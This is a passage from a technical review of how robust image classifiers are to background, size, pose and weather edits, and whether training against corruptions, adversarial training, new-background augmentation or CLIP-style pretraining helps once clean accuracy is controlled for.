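| ResNet-152 | 81.7 | 89 | 73 |
| DeiT3-Base | 83.7 | 91 | 79 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.8 | 93 | 79 |
| DeiT3-Huge | 85.1 | 92 | 81 |

As on ImageNet-E, much of the trend comes from differences between older and newer designs. ResNet-152 is 10 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on ImageNet but only one point more accurate on the most strongly changed pictures. The newer ConvNeXt and DeiT3 networks (DeiT3 is a vision transformer with an improved training method) do better than all the ResNets.

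Here too, the ranking of models depends on the measure. DeiT3-Base has a lower relative corruption error than ConvNeXt-Base because it loses slightly less accuracy as the changes get stronger. But ConvNeXt-Base classifies more pictures correctly on average over all strengths, 89% compared with 87%. It also scores higher after Dünkel and colleagues subtract the accuracy that the trend line predicts.

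Larger networks don't seem to be more robust than their clean accuracy suggests. Larger DeiT3 networks do better on the changed pictures, but Dünkel and colleagues found that their higher clean accuracy explains the improvement. After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation between size and accuracy on the changed pictures is −0.36. This evidence is weak because it comes from five networks in one family.

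CLIP again does better than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest. The largest version gets 76.3% on ImageNet and 83% on the most strongly changed pictures, compared with 84.3% and 80% for ConvNeXt-Large. But three of the four automatic checks use CLIP to decide whether a picture still shows the right object. These checks are therefore more likely to have thrown out pictures that confuse CLIP, which gives it an advantage.

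Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model has learned its own associations, so prompting it for snow may also change other things that usually appear with snow. They accept that a failure therefore can't always be attributed to the intended change, and that models may respond differently to generated pictures than to photographs.

Real photographs of bad weather may be hard to classify for reasons besides the weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on an existing collection of real photographs, and it got 68% of that collection's bad-weather pictures right. On generated pictures of the same kinds of object, its accuracy stayed around 95% until the weather became fairly severe. They think the real photographs are harder partly because many are also noisy, small or poorly framed.

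### Which tests support the trend?

Outside ImageNet-E, ObjectNet gives the strongest support for the trend because it compares many models on real photographs. ImageNet-9 supports the trend for backgrounds but tests few networks. The exceptions come from SI-Score, which compares models of similar clean accuracy and measures how evenly each one performs. DeepFashion Remixed and PUG: Animals neither support nor contradict the trend, since their networks learn from separate training sets.

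| Test | What changes | Models | Relation to clean accuracy | Main confound | Supports the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (Taori and colleagues) | Pose, viewpoint, background | 78 standard models | $r^2$ of 0.95 | Clutter and small objects | Yes |
| ObjectNet (Djolonga and colleagues) | Pose, viewpoint, background | 39 models, varied training | Rank correlation of 0.84 | Image size at test time | Yes, less closely |
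| ImageNet-9 | Background | 10 | Higher accuracy on random backgrounds; gap shrinks in points but much less on the probit scale | Cutting and pasting | Yes for accuracy, weakly for the gap |
| CNS-Bench | Weather and style | 16 of more than 40 | Correlation of 0.76 with accuracy and −0.86 with the drop | Unintended changes by the diffusion model | Yes, but not for pose or size |
| SI-Score (Yung and colleagues) | Size, position, rotation | A few matched or contrasting pairs | Models with similar accuracy differ; CLIP is steadier than a more accurate ResNet-50 | Pasted and partly cut-off objects | No, for evenness across positions |
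| SI-Score (Djolonga and colleagues) | Size, position, rotation | 2 designs, 5 amounts of data | Not measured directly | Only 614 original objects | Not tested |
| DeepFashion Remixed | Size, viewpoint, zoom, hidden parts | Mostly versions of ResNet-50 | Uses its own training set and labels | Garment shape changes with viewpoint | Not tested |
| PUG: Animals | Background, size, texture, camera angle | 1 design | Uses its own training set | Rendered pictures | Not tested |

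## Does training against corruptions help against attribute changes?

Training against corruptions helps very little with most attribute changes. Methods that make a ResNet-50 much more accurate on corrupted images leave its accuracy on ImageNet-E close to the level expected from its clean accuracy. These methods also rarely do much harm, except on patterned backgrounds. CLIP is harder to judge because its clean accuracy differs so much from that of the networks it has to be compared with.

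### Seven specially trained ResNet-50s

Li and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-E alongside seven trained in other ways. Four used stylized images, AugMix, ANT or DeepAugment, all of which lower mCE. The "debiased" network was trained to recognise both the shape and the texture in pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a chimpanzee with the skin of a lemon. Another used a heavy mixture of standard augmentations, and the last used adversarial training.

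| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop, busier background | Drop, animal at 5% | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.69 | 13.35 | 21.26 | 15.72 |
| Stylized images | 91.57 | 12.19 | 24.23 | 16.98 |
| Debiased | 93.34 | 11.45 | 19.27 | 14.22 |
| AugMix | 93.50 | 8.38 | 21.42 | 14.70 |
| ANT | 91.87 | 11.94 | 21.49 | 16.23 |
| DeepAugment | 92.88 | 12.37 | 21.28 | 15.28 |
| Heavy standard augmentation | 94.55 | 7.38 | 17.46 | 11.82 |
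| Adversarial | 81.96 | 13.62 | 25.51 | 18.99 |

The network trained on stylized images has a much better mCE than the ordinary one, 69.3% against 76.7%, but loses three points more when the animal shrinks to 5% of the picture. Li and colleagues looked at heat maps of the image regions behind its predictions and found that it sometimes misidentifies the animal even when it focuses on it. For example, it mistakes a small sea urchin for an acorn, which has a similar outline. They suspect that the network relies too much on shape, and that texture matters more when an object is small.

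AugMix reduces the accuracy drop from busier backgrounds by five points but does not reduce the drop for small animals. It barely helps with random backgrounds, where the drop is 12.94 points instead of 13.34. AugMix may help more with busier backgrounds because they mostly add texture behind the animal, which is closer to a corruption than a change of scene is. It also reduces the drop for rotated animals from 25.1 to 22.4 points, and rotation is one of the operations it uses in training.

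DeepAugment lowers mCE more than the other three methods for training against corruptions, but it reduces the average accuracy drop on ImageNet-E by less than half a point. Only heavy standard augmentation reduces the drop by a large amount, and the network trained with it also has the highest clean accuracy.

### Controlling for clean accuracy

Li and colleagues conclude that some robustly trained models are less robust to attribute changes than ordinary ones. Their main example is a network trained on stylized images, which they describe as having similar ImageNet accuracy to the ordinary network. But it is 1.1 points less accurate on ImageNet-E's unedited photographs, and a one-point difference there corresponds to a larger difference on images of small animals.

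The probit line through the 14 standard networks predicts 70.7% accuracy on small animals for a network with the ordinary ResNet-50's clean accuracy, and 67.2% for one with the stylized-image network's clean accuracy. The stylized-image network actually reaches 67.3%, so its lower clean accuracy accounts for almost all of the apparent harm.

The same method works for busier backgrounds. The line through the 14 standard networks is

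$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_2) \approx 1.07\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_1) - 0.64$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.84, about as good as for small animals. The table compares each network's accuracy with what the two lines predict.

| Training | Animal at 5%, expected (%) | Actual (%) | Busier background, expected (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.7 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| Stylized images | 67.2 | 67.3 | 79.8 | 79.4 |
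| Debiased | 72.8 | 74.1 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| AugMix | 73.3 | 72.1 | 83.7 | 85.1 |
| ANT | 68.1 | 70.4 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| DeepAugment | 71.3 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Heavy standard augmentation | 77.0 | 77.1 | 86.0 | 87.2 |

On small animals, every network is within 2.5 points of its expected accuracy. Some of the standard networks miss by more than that, so these gaps are not good evidence of either benefit or harm. (The stylized-image and ANT networks are slightly less accurate than any of the 14, but the lines only have to stretch by half a point to reach them.)

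The evidence that training against corruptions helps is slightly stronger for busier backgrounds. The ordinary ResNet-50 is 2.7 points below the line, and all six of the other networks in the table are closer to it or above it. AugMix makes the largest difference of the four corruption methods, moving the network to 1.4 points above the line. ResNet-101 is also 2.4 points below, which suggests that ordinary ResNets have a real weakness with busier backgrounds and that AugMix partly fixes it. But these results come from one trained copy of each network, and separately trained copies can differ by a point or more.

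A simpler check is to fit a straight line relating clean accuracy to the average drop over all ten edits in the 14 standard networks. This line predicts the average drop of each of these six specially trained networks to within 0.7 points. Heavy standard augmentation, the most successful method, has an average drop only 0.6 points smaller than predicted.

The claimed harm mostly disappears after controlling for clean accuracy. Li and colleagues' other conclusion holds up well: corruption benchmarks don't show how well a model handles attribute changes. Stylized images, ANT and DeepAugment all put a ResNet-50 far above the trend for corrupted images, but none of them does so for small animals.

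The lost accuracy still matters, even when a comparison controls for clean accuracy. For recognising small animals, the ordinary ResNet-50 is a better choice than the one trained on stylized images, because its accuracy on them is four points higher.

### Patterned backgrounds

Li and colleagues also placed the animals on four patterns: leopard skin, checks, stripes and the "eight diagrams", Chinese symbols each made of three broken or unbroken lines. The table gives the drop in accuracy for each pattern.

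| Training | Leopard | Eight diagrams | Checks | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.5 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Stylized images | 28.8 | 42.8 | 40.4 | 38.9 |
| Debiased | 24.8 | 30.7 | 26.2 | 30.2 |
| AugMix | 36.2 | 37.3 | 24.7 | 27.8 |
| ANT | 33.8 | 32.8 | 40.0 | 37.2 |
| DeepAugment | 30.1 | 35.2 | 33.4 | 31.1 |
| Heavy standard augmentation | 21.6 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| Adversarial | 56.9 | 44.8 | 49.5 | 35.0 |

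Every specially trained network except the heavily augmented one loses more accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 on the eight diagrams, but most of them lose less on leopard skin. The stylized-image network's accuracy on the animals is 5.6 points higher than the ordinary network's on leopard skin, but 15.6 points lower on the eight diagrams.

A 1.1-point difference in accuracy on unedited photographs is very unlikely to explain the 15.6-point gap, especially when the same network does better on another pattern. AugMix and the debiased network are more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on unedited photographs, yet they also get fewer animals right on the eight diagrams. These results are the best evidence in ImageNet-E that training for robustness can do harm.

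The results for the stylized-image network make sense if it relies on shape. Leopard skin is a texture, which it has learned to ignore, while the other three patterns consist of bold lines and edges. The network classifies a goldfish on the eight-diagrams background as a dishwasher, and Li and colleagues suspect it mistook the symbols for dishes. ANT and the debiased network classify a sea slug on the same background as a shopping basket.

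The evidence is limited to four background patterns, though, and few animals appear in front of anything like them. The other standard networks have no published results on these backgrounds, so it isn't possible to fit a trend line.

### The same methods on generated pictures

A test on different images also found no benefit. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to generate pictures of household objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept 4,835 pictures that several networks misclassified but people could still recognise. About three quarters of these have an unusual background.

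| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.8 | 81.7 | 10.2 |
| Stylized images | 63.4 | 78.5 | 8.8 |
| AugMix | 66.9 | 74.7 | 8.8 |
| ANT | 66.0 | 76.7 | 10.1 |
| DeepAugment | 66.5 | 70.3 | 9.4 |

All four methods lower mCE, but none raises accuracy on ImageNet-D. This lack of improvement is more striking because Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to help select the difficult pictures, which should put that network at a disadvantage.

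The small losses are weaker evidence, because all five networks get about nine in ten pictures wrong and the largest gap between them is about 70 pictures. A test this hard can show that a method doesn't solve the problem, but it is a poor way to tell whether the method makes things slightly worse.

### Adversarial training

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the largest average drop of the eight, 18.99 points. It classifies 56.5% of small animals correctly, 15 points less than the ordinary network. Li and colleagues found the same problem in other architectures, and it got worse when training used larger perturbations. They conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to attribute changes.

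This network is clearly the worse choice for edited animals, but the trend line can't show whether it does worse than its accuracy on unedited photographs would suggest. It gets only 82% of those photographs right, while the networks used to fit the line get 92% to 96%. Extending the line for small animals to 82% gives an expected accuracy of 44%. The network beats that by 13 points, which would make it seem extraordinarily robust. But other slopes that fit the standard networks acceptably give expected accuracies from about 36% to 52%, a range too wide to be useful. A standard network with 82% accuracy on the unedited photographs would be a much better comparison.

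Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained to resist image changes limited in total size (the $\ell_2$ norm) and half to resist changes limited in each pixel ($\ell_\infty$). On ImageNet-C, all of them kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as ordinary networks. On ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds, they kept a smaller share than ordinary networks did. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on backgrounds, which corruption leaves in place and ObjectNet changes.

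However, the share of accuracy that a network keeps does not control well for clean accuracy, because the two also change together among ordinary networks. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, VGG-19 gets 62.8% on ImageNet and keeps 43% of that on ObjectNet, while a wide ResNet-101 gets 69.2% and keeps 50%. One would therefore expect an adversarially trained network to keep a smaller share on ObjectNet even if the training only lowered its clean accuracy.

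ImageNet-9 raises a similar problem. One $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 loses 18.9% of its accuracy when a random background replaces one from the same group, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. But Xiao and colleagues found that MobileNet-v3, a small network with ordinary training, loses 19.5%. The $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50's larger loss than the ordinary version's could again come partly from being a weaker classifier.

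The better evidence comes from adding noise to either the object or its background and comparing how much each harms performance. Moayeri and colleagues scale this measure to account for how well each network tolerates noise in general. As the strength of $\ell_2$ training increases, networks become less sensitive to the object relative to the background on both datasets they used. For $\ell_\infty$ training, this happens on only one.

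They also have a theory that predicts the difference. In a linear regression with weights $\theta$, let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be the ordinary mean squared error and $\epsilon$ the largest change an attacker can make, measured by the $p$-norm. The error under attack is then

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

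where $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, and the type of attack determines how to measure their size.

Suppose an object feature and a background feature predict the label equally well in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object feature, or 0.5 on each. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the penalty depends on the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, which is 1 in the first case and $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ in the second, so using the background reduces the penalty. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it depends on the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases. Using the background then helps only if its feature varies on a larger scale, so that an attacker needs a bigger change to disguise it.

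The theory is about regression with a few features, not image classification, but it correctly predicts that $\ell_2$ training should have the more consistent effect. The theory and the noise experiments together make it plausible that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. It is unclear how much this adds to the loss from lower clean accuracy.

### Training on new backgrounds and positions

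Li and colleagues tested the reverse, whether training on attribute changes also improves corruption robustness. They randomly replaced backgrounds while training a ResNet-50, though only 8,781 training images had the masks needed to do this. Even so, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0%, average accuracy on ImageNet-E rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, and mCE fell from 68.6% to 65.8%.

The improvement in mCE corresponds to about two points of accuracy on corrupted images. Among standard models, a 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy comes with a gain of about 2.5 points on corrupted images, so the new backgrounds probably helped by making the network a better classifier in general.

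*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with all of ImageNet. It cuts the object out of each training picture, fills the hole, and pastes the object onto another filled-in background at a new size and position. The paper trained ten networks with and without this method, using the usual augmentations in both cases.

For a base-sized vision transformer, the method raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points and ImageNet-C accuracy by 11.2. The trend for standard models predicts a gain of about 6 points on ImageNet-C, but that trend comes from older convolutional networks and may not hold for transformers. If it does hold, training on attribute changes helps with corruptions more than training on corruptions helps with attribute changes.

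Most of the other networks also improved on both. Nauen and colleagues measure sensitivity to position by how much accuracy falls, relative to the centre, when the object is elsewhere in the frame. These are some of their results:

| Network | Gain in ImageNet accuracy (points) | Loss away from centre, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | −0.1 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| DeiT-B | 0.0 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
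| ViT-S | 2.3 | 22.8 | 19.9 |
| DeiT-L | 3.1 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| ViT-B | 3.5 | 23.2 | 16.9 |
| ViT-L | 4.5 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 24.0 | 16.4 |

Among the six plain transformers, those that gained more clean accuracy also became less sensitive to position. DeiT-S improved on neither measure and did slightly worse on several tests of distribution shift. But ResNet-50's accuracy loss away from the centre shrank by almost a third with hardly any gain in clean accuracy. Training can evidently change how a network handles position without changing its ImageNet score much.

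Zhang and colleagues found the same for ObjectNet. They fine-tuned one ResNet-18 on ImageNet alone and another on ImageNet plus generated pictures of objects in varied settings. The second was 3.2 points less accurate on ImageNet but 1.3 points more accurate on ObjectNet.

### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

In CLIP, the two kinds of robustness seem to change in opposite directions. Li and colleagues tested a base-sized CLIP transformer zero-shot and again after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

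| Measure | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| mCE (%, lower is better) | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Accuracy on unedited ImageNet-E photographs (%) | 80.0 | 93.7 |
| Average accuracy on edited photographs (%) | 62.1 | 77.2 |
| Drop, busier background (points) | 15.3 | 11.8 |
| Drop, animal at 5% (points) | 25.3 | 23.3 |

Zero-shot CLIP has a better mCE than the fine-tuned model but is much less accurate on edited animals. About 90% of that accuracy gap exists before any editing. The fine-tuned model is 13.7 points more accurate on the unedited photographs and 15.1 points more accurate on the edited ones. Most of zero-shot CLIP's low score therefore comes from difficulty classifying ImageNet's animals in general.

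The mCE figures also need caution. AlexNet errs on about 79% of corrupted images on average, so zero-shot CLIP's mCE of 43.1% implies an error rate of about 34%. The zero-shot model already errs on 31.7% of clean images, so corruption would hardly affect it. That is hard to believe, because noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy in other tests. If 43.1% is instead the plain error rate, and the fine-tuned figure is a true mCE, then the fine-tuned model is better on corrupted images too.

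Li and colleagues also tested nine zero-shot CLIP models, which follow a separate trend from the standard networks. Their accuracy on unedited photographs ranges from 72% to 88%, and its correlation with the average drop is −0.86, almost the same as among the 14 standard networks. The largest CLIP with a ResNet design classifies 85.7% of unedited photographs correctly and loses 14.6 points on average, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet-50, which starts seven points higher. Large CLIP models may therefore be more robust than standard networks with the same clean accuracy, but there are no standard networks in that accuracy range to compare them with.

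The fine-tuned CLIP transformer does worse than comparable standard networks. The trend lines predict 73.9% accuracy on small animals and 84.1% with busier backgrounds, but it gets 70.4% and 81.9%. Its accuracy drops by about 18 points on average, compared with the 14 expected from its clean accuracy. This gap is much larger than for any of the six ResNet-50s, so clean accuracy does not explain the transformer's worse performance.

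Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that CLIP has used some of its capacity for robustness to other kinds of shift, leaving less for attribute changes. A much larger fine-tuned CLIP model has an average drop of 8.5 points, almost exactly what its clean accuracy predicts. This is consistent with the idea that only the smaller network lacked capacity, but the smaller network might instead have been fine-tuned badly. Training CLIP models of several sizes on the same pictures, and fine-tuning them all in the same way, would help distinguish between these explanations.

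### CLIP at equal accuracy

A broader comparison suggests that CLIP's advantage depends on the attribute. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models not trained on captions. For each of ten labels in ImageNet-X, they plotted accuracy on the photographs with that label against accuracy on the whole set.

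At equal overall accuracy, zero-shot CLIP does better than the other models when the object is unusually small or large, about as well when the background is unusual, and worse when the pose is unusual or the object is only partly visible. The overall accuracy and the accuracy on these unusual images both come from ImageNet photographs, so CLIP's different training data can't distort this comparison as it can when the second set of images comes from another source.

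Training data also matter among CLIP models. Models trained on OpenAI's original collection handle backgrounds and poses better than those trained on LAION, but the LAION models handle unusual shapes better. Tu and colleagues found that models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pictures all follow the same trend between accuracy and robustness, so more pictures of the same kind make CLIP more accurate but not more robust at a given accuracy.

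The result for poses seems to conflict with SI-Score, where Yung and colleagues found CLIP more robust to rotation than an ordinary ResNet-50 that had higher ImageNet accuracy. This may be partly because rotating a cut-out object is a simpler change than photographing an animal in an odd posture. SI-Score also uses pasted objects and only a few models, so the ImageNet-X comparison is stronger.

Pose is difficult for CLIP. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022), a zero-shot CLIP model trained on 400 million images is 30.1% accurate when objects appear in a standard view. Its accuracy falls to 23.6% when the background varies, 18.4% when size varies and 16.0% when pose varies. A version trained on 2 billion LAION images is 3.2 points more accurate when the background varies, but no more accurate when size or pose varies.

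### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP differs from a standard classifier in several ways, including its use of captions, its training method and its very large set of training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates which of these differences makes CLIP robust.

Researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one network on these pictures with captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both networks followed roughly the same trend on new photographs, sketches and ObjectNet, and neither came close to CLIP's effective robustness. Starting with CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

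Then they removed most of the language from YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned photographs on which CLIP does become robust. They trained a network first on the pictures alone, then on simple labels, which they assigned to the 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and the two had similar effective robustness.

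Fang and colleagues also ruled out the wording of the class names and the training loss as explanations for CLIP's robustness. Some wordings seemed to increase effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images, and that captions matter mainly because they make such images easy to collect.

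The experiments with the same pictures are convincing evidence that captions alone don't make a model robust. The claim about varied pictures is less certain, because Fang and colleagues used ImageNet as the clean test for models trained on YFCC. Shi and colleagues later showed that this choice alone can make such models look more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

The conclusion also covers only natural changes, such as those in ObjectNet, not corruptions or edited photographs. Varied training images could plausibly explain why CLIP does well on both corrupted images and unusually small objects, since web collections contain many of both. Repeating Fang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-E would show whether the same training images account for both results.

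## Why can ImageNet accuracy miss a sensitivity to attributes?

Models with similar accuracy on unedited photographs can differ in how sensitive they are to background changes. On ImageNet-E's 4,352 unedited photographs, ResNet-50 is 92.7% accurate and DenseNet-169 is 92.4% accurate, a gap of 14 pictures. With busier backgrounds, ResNet-50 loses 13.35 percentage points and DenseNet-169 loses only 8.43, so DenseNet-169 classifies 200 more pictures correctly.

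### Networks with equal accuracy

For other pairs of almost equally accurate networks in Li and colleagues' results, which network loses more accuracy can depend on the edit. ResNet-50 loses more than EfficientNet-B0 with busier backgrounds but less with random ones, so even robustness to backgrounds isn't a single quantity. ResNeSt-50 and ViT-B lose about the same amount when the background changes, but ResNeSt-50 loses 3.5 points more on small animals.

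The larger gaps are too big to come from the choice of photographs, which would rarely shift the difference between two networks by more than two points. Differences between trained copies of the same network may explain some of them, since the two versions of ViT-S differ by 1.7 points with busier backgrounds and by 2.9 on small animals. Pairs picked for their contrast also exaggerate the usual difference, because most of the 14 standard networks lie close to the trend.

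Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found that networks with similar ImageNet accuracy also differ in the types of mistakes they make and in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

There are at least four plausible explanations for why clean accuracy misses these weaknesses, and more than one could be right.

### Test photographs resemble training photographs

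ImageNet's validation photographs come from the same sources as its training photographs, so they show objects in similar places, sizes and settings. A network can rely on these regularities and still score highly.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy falls to chance when the positions no longer match the shapes, because it learned to use the shapes' positions instead of their appearance.

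At least three features distinguish the classes in the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Testing the network on pictures arranged the same way can't reveal which feature it uses. A convolutional network would avoid the position shortcut because its filters slide across the image, but it could still learn to associate cows with grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

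Simple arithmetic shows how little a shortcut can cost. If a share $q$ of the test photographs have an unusual setting, clean accuracy is

$$acc_1 = (1-q)\,a_{usual} + q\,a_{unusual}$$

where $a_{usual}$ and $a_{unusual}$ are the network's accuracies in the two kinds of setting. Suppose 2% of photographs have an unusual setting and a network is 50 points less accurate on them. Its clean accuracy is then only one point lower than if it handled both equally well. If the shortcut also helps with one more ordinary photograph in a hundred, it costs nothing.

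ImageNet has strong regularities of this kind. *Corner Cases* measures how close each object is to the centre of its picture and how much of the picture its bounding box fills. In most classes the objects are close to the centre, and on average they fill about half of the picture. They rarely appear in the corners. This is true of both the training and validation photographs.

The paper also tests what happens when these regularities disappear. It cuts out each object with its bounding box, shrinks it, and pastes it in the centre or top right corner of a picture with its original object removed. These are the results for two ResNet-50s when the object fills 14% of the picture:

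| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Centre, own background (%) | Corner, own background (%) | Centre, random background (%) | Corner, random background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| Heavier augmentation | 80.3 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 33.3 | 20.0 |

Heavier augmentation raises clean accuracy by 4.2 points but lowers accuracy by 7.4 points when the object is in a corner on an unfamiliar background. Accuracy in this setting also falls for the smaller and larger objects in the test. Clean accuracy can miss these drops because the usual test almost never includes this layout.

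The objects are still recognisable. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of pictures from all the layouts, a ResNet-50 classifies 70.0% of these objects correctly in the corner on random backgrounds, and 69.8% in the centre. This suggests that networks fail mainly because their training didn't require them to handle such pictures. But some of the improvement may come from learning to spot the pasted rectangle, because the fine-tuning pictures were made the same way as the test pictures.

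Shared regularities explain how ImageNet accuracy can miss a weakness. They do not explain why ResNet-50 is more sensitive to busier backgrounds than DenseNet-169, since both learned from the same photographs, or why networks with higher clean accuracy usually lose less accuracy on ImageNet-E.

### Training can leave the choice of cue open

Two networks can learn different rules from the same photographs if both rules classify them accurately. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on the ordinary test (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, may then determine which model the procedure returns.

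Underspecification differs from a structural problem, in which relying on a misleading cue improves the ordinary test score. Identically trained networks should all have the same weakness if the problem is purely structural, but their weaknesses should differ if the cause is underspecification.

To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed. They also pretrained a larger ResNet on a much larger set of images, then fine-tuned it 30 times. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in brackets. All corruptions are at severity 5.

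| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | Larger ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varies about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. Clean accuracy barely predicts which ResNet-50 does better on a given corruption. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, pixelation also reversed the order of networks more often than any other corruption, and some of those reversals could be due to chance in training.

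The differences are much smaller on ObjectNet, which is closer to an attribute test. The ResNet-50s' accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so random numbers alone are unlikely to produce a five-point gap like the one between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. D'Amour and colleagues did find that the copies differ more than they would if their errors fell at random. Pairs of copies also give different answers on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. But accuracy on ObjectNet is around 26%, so most answers are wrong, and two networks can easily make different mistakes without relying on different cues.

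The average could hide differences between the copies, since one might do better with unusual backgrounds and another with unusual angles. Testing the 50 copies on ImageNet-E would show whether they differ in this way.

Larger changes to training matter much more. *Corner Cases* includes two ResNet-50s with clean accuracies of 80.2% and 80.3%. When the object fills a quarter of the picture and sits in the corner on a random background, one gets 55.6% right and the other 36.4%. They have the same architecture, so this 19-point gap most likely comes from how they were trained. D'Amour and colleagues also attribute underspecification to choices made for convenience, such as how the step size changes during training.

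The evidence suggests that models with the same clean accuracy can rely on different cues, and that these cues depend more on the architecture and training recipe than on chance. It doesn't explain why one recipe leads to worse cues than another.

### Corruptions and edits change different things

Noise, blur and compression change an image's pixel statistics, such as the amount of fine detail. Moving an animal or replacing its background mostly preserves these statistics but changes how the animal relates to the scene. A network could learn to handle one kind of change without learning much about the other.

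Two earlier results fit this account. Recomputing a network's batch normalisation averages usually helps with corrupted images but made no difference on ImageNet-E. Networks trained against corruptions were about as accurate on small animals as their clean accuracy predicted. The repeated ResNet-50s add some support, because training details that strongly affect accuracy on pixelated images hardly affect accuracy on ObjectNet.

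Corruptions and attribute changes partly overlap, however. Shrinking an animal removes fine detail, much as pixelation does, and AugMix helped a ResNet-50 handle busier backgrounds. Nauen and colleagues found that training on new backgrounds and positions also improved accuracy on ImageNet-C. Some of what a network learns must therefore help with both kinds of change.

This account also explains why a good ImageNet-C score doesn't guarantee a good ImageNet-E score. It doesn't fully explain why clean accuracy misses a weakness, because that also depends on ordinary test photographs rarely exposing the weakness.

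### Many networks may share a background cue

The theorem behind the straight-line trend assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier. This is reasonable for a shift in a random direction in a high-dimensional space, but less so for a change of background. If most networks learn to associate leaves with robins, then replacing the leaves shifts the image in a direction that those networks use to recognize robins.

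In an invented example, two classifiers use one feature from the object, with class means of ±1.30, and one from the background, with class means of ±0.67. Both features have a standard deviation of 1. Classifier A gives the object feature a weight of 0.95 and the background feature 0.30, while classifier B gives them 0.80 and 0.60. New backgrounds then change the background feature's class means to ∓0.33, so it points slightly towards the wrong class.

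| Classifier | Weight on background | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 92.5 | 87.3 |
| B | 0.60 | 92.5 | 80.0 |

The two classifiers are equally accurate until the backgrounds change, and then B is 7 points worse. If instead every classifier gave the background the same weight, they would all lose the same amount on the probit scale, and the trend would be lower but still straight. A shared cue therefore weakens the trend only if classifiers rely on it to different degrees.

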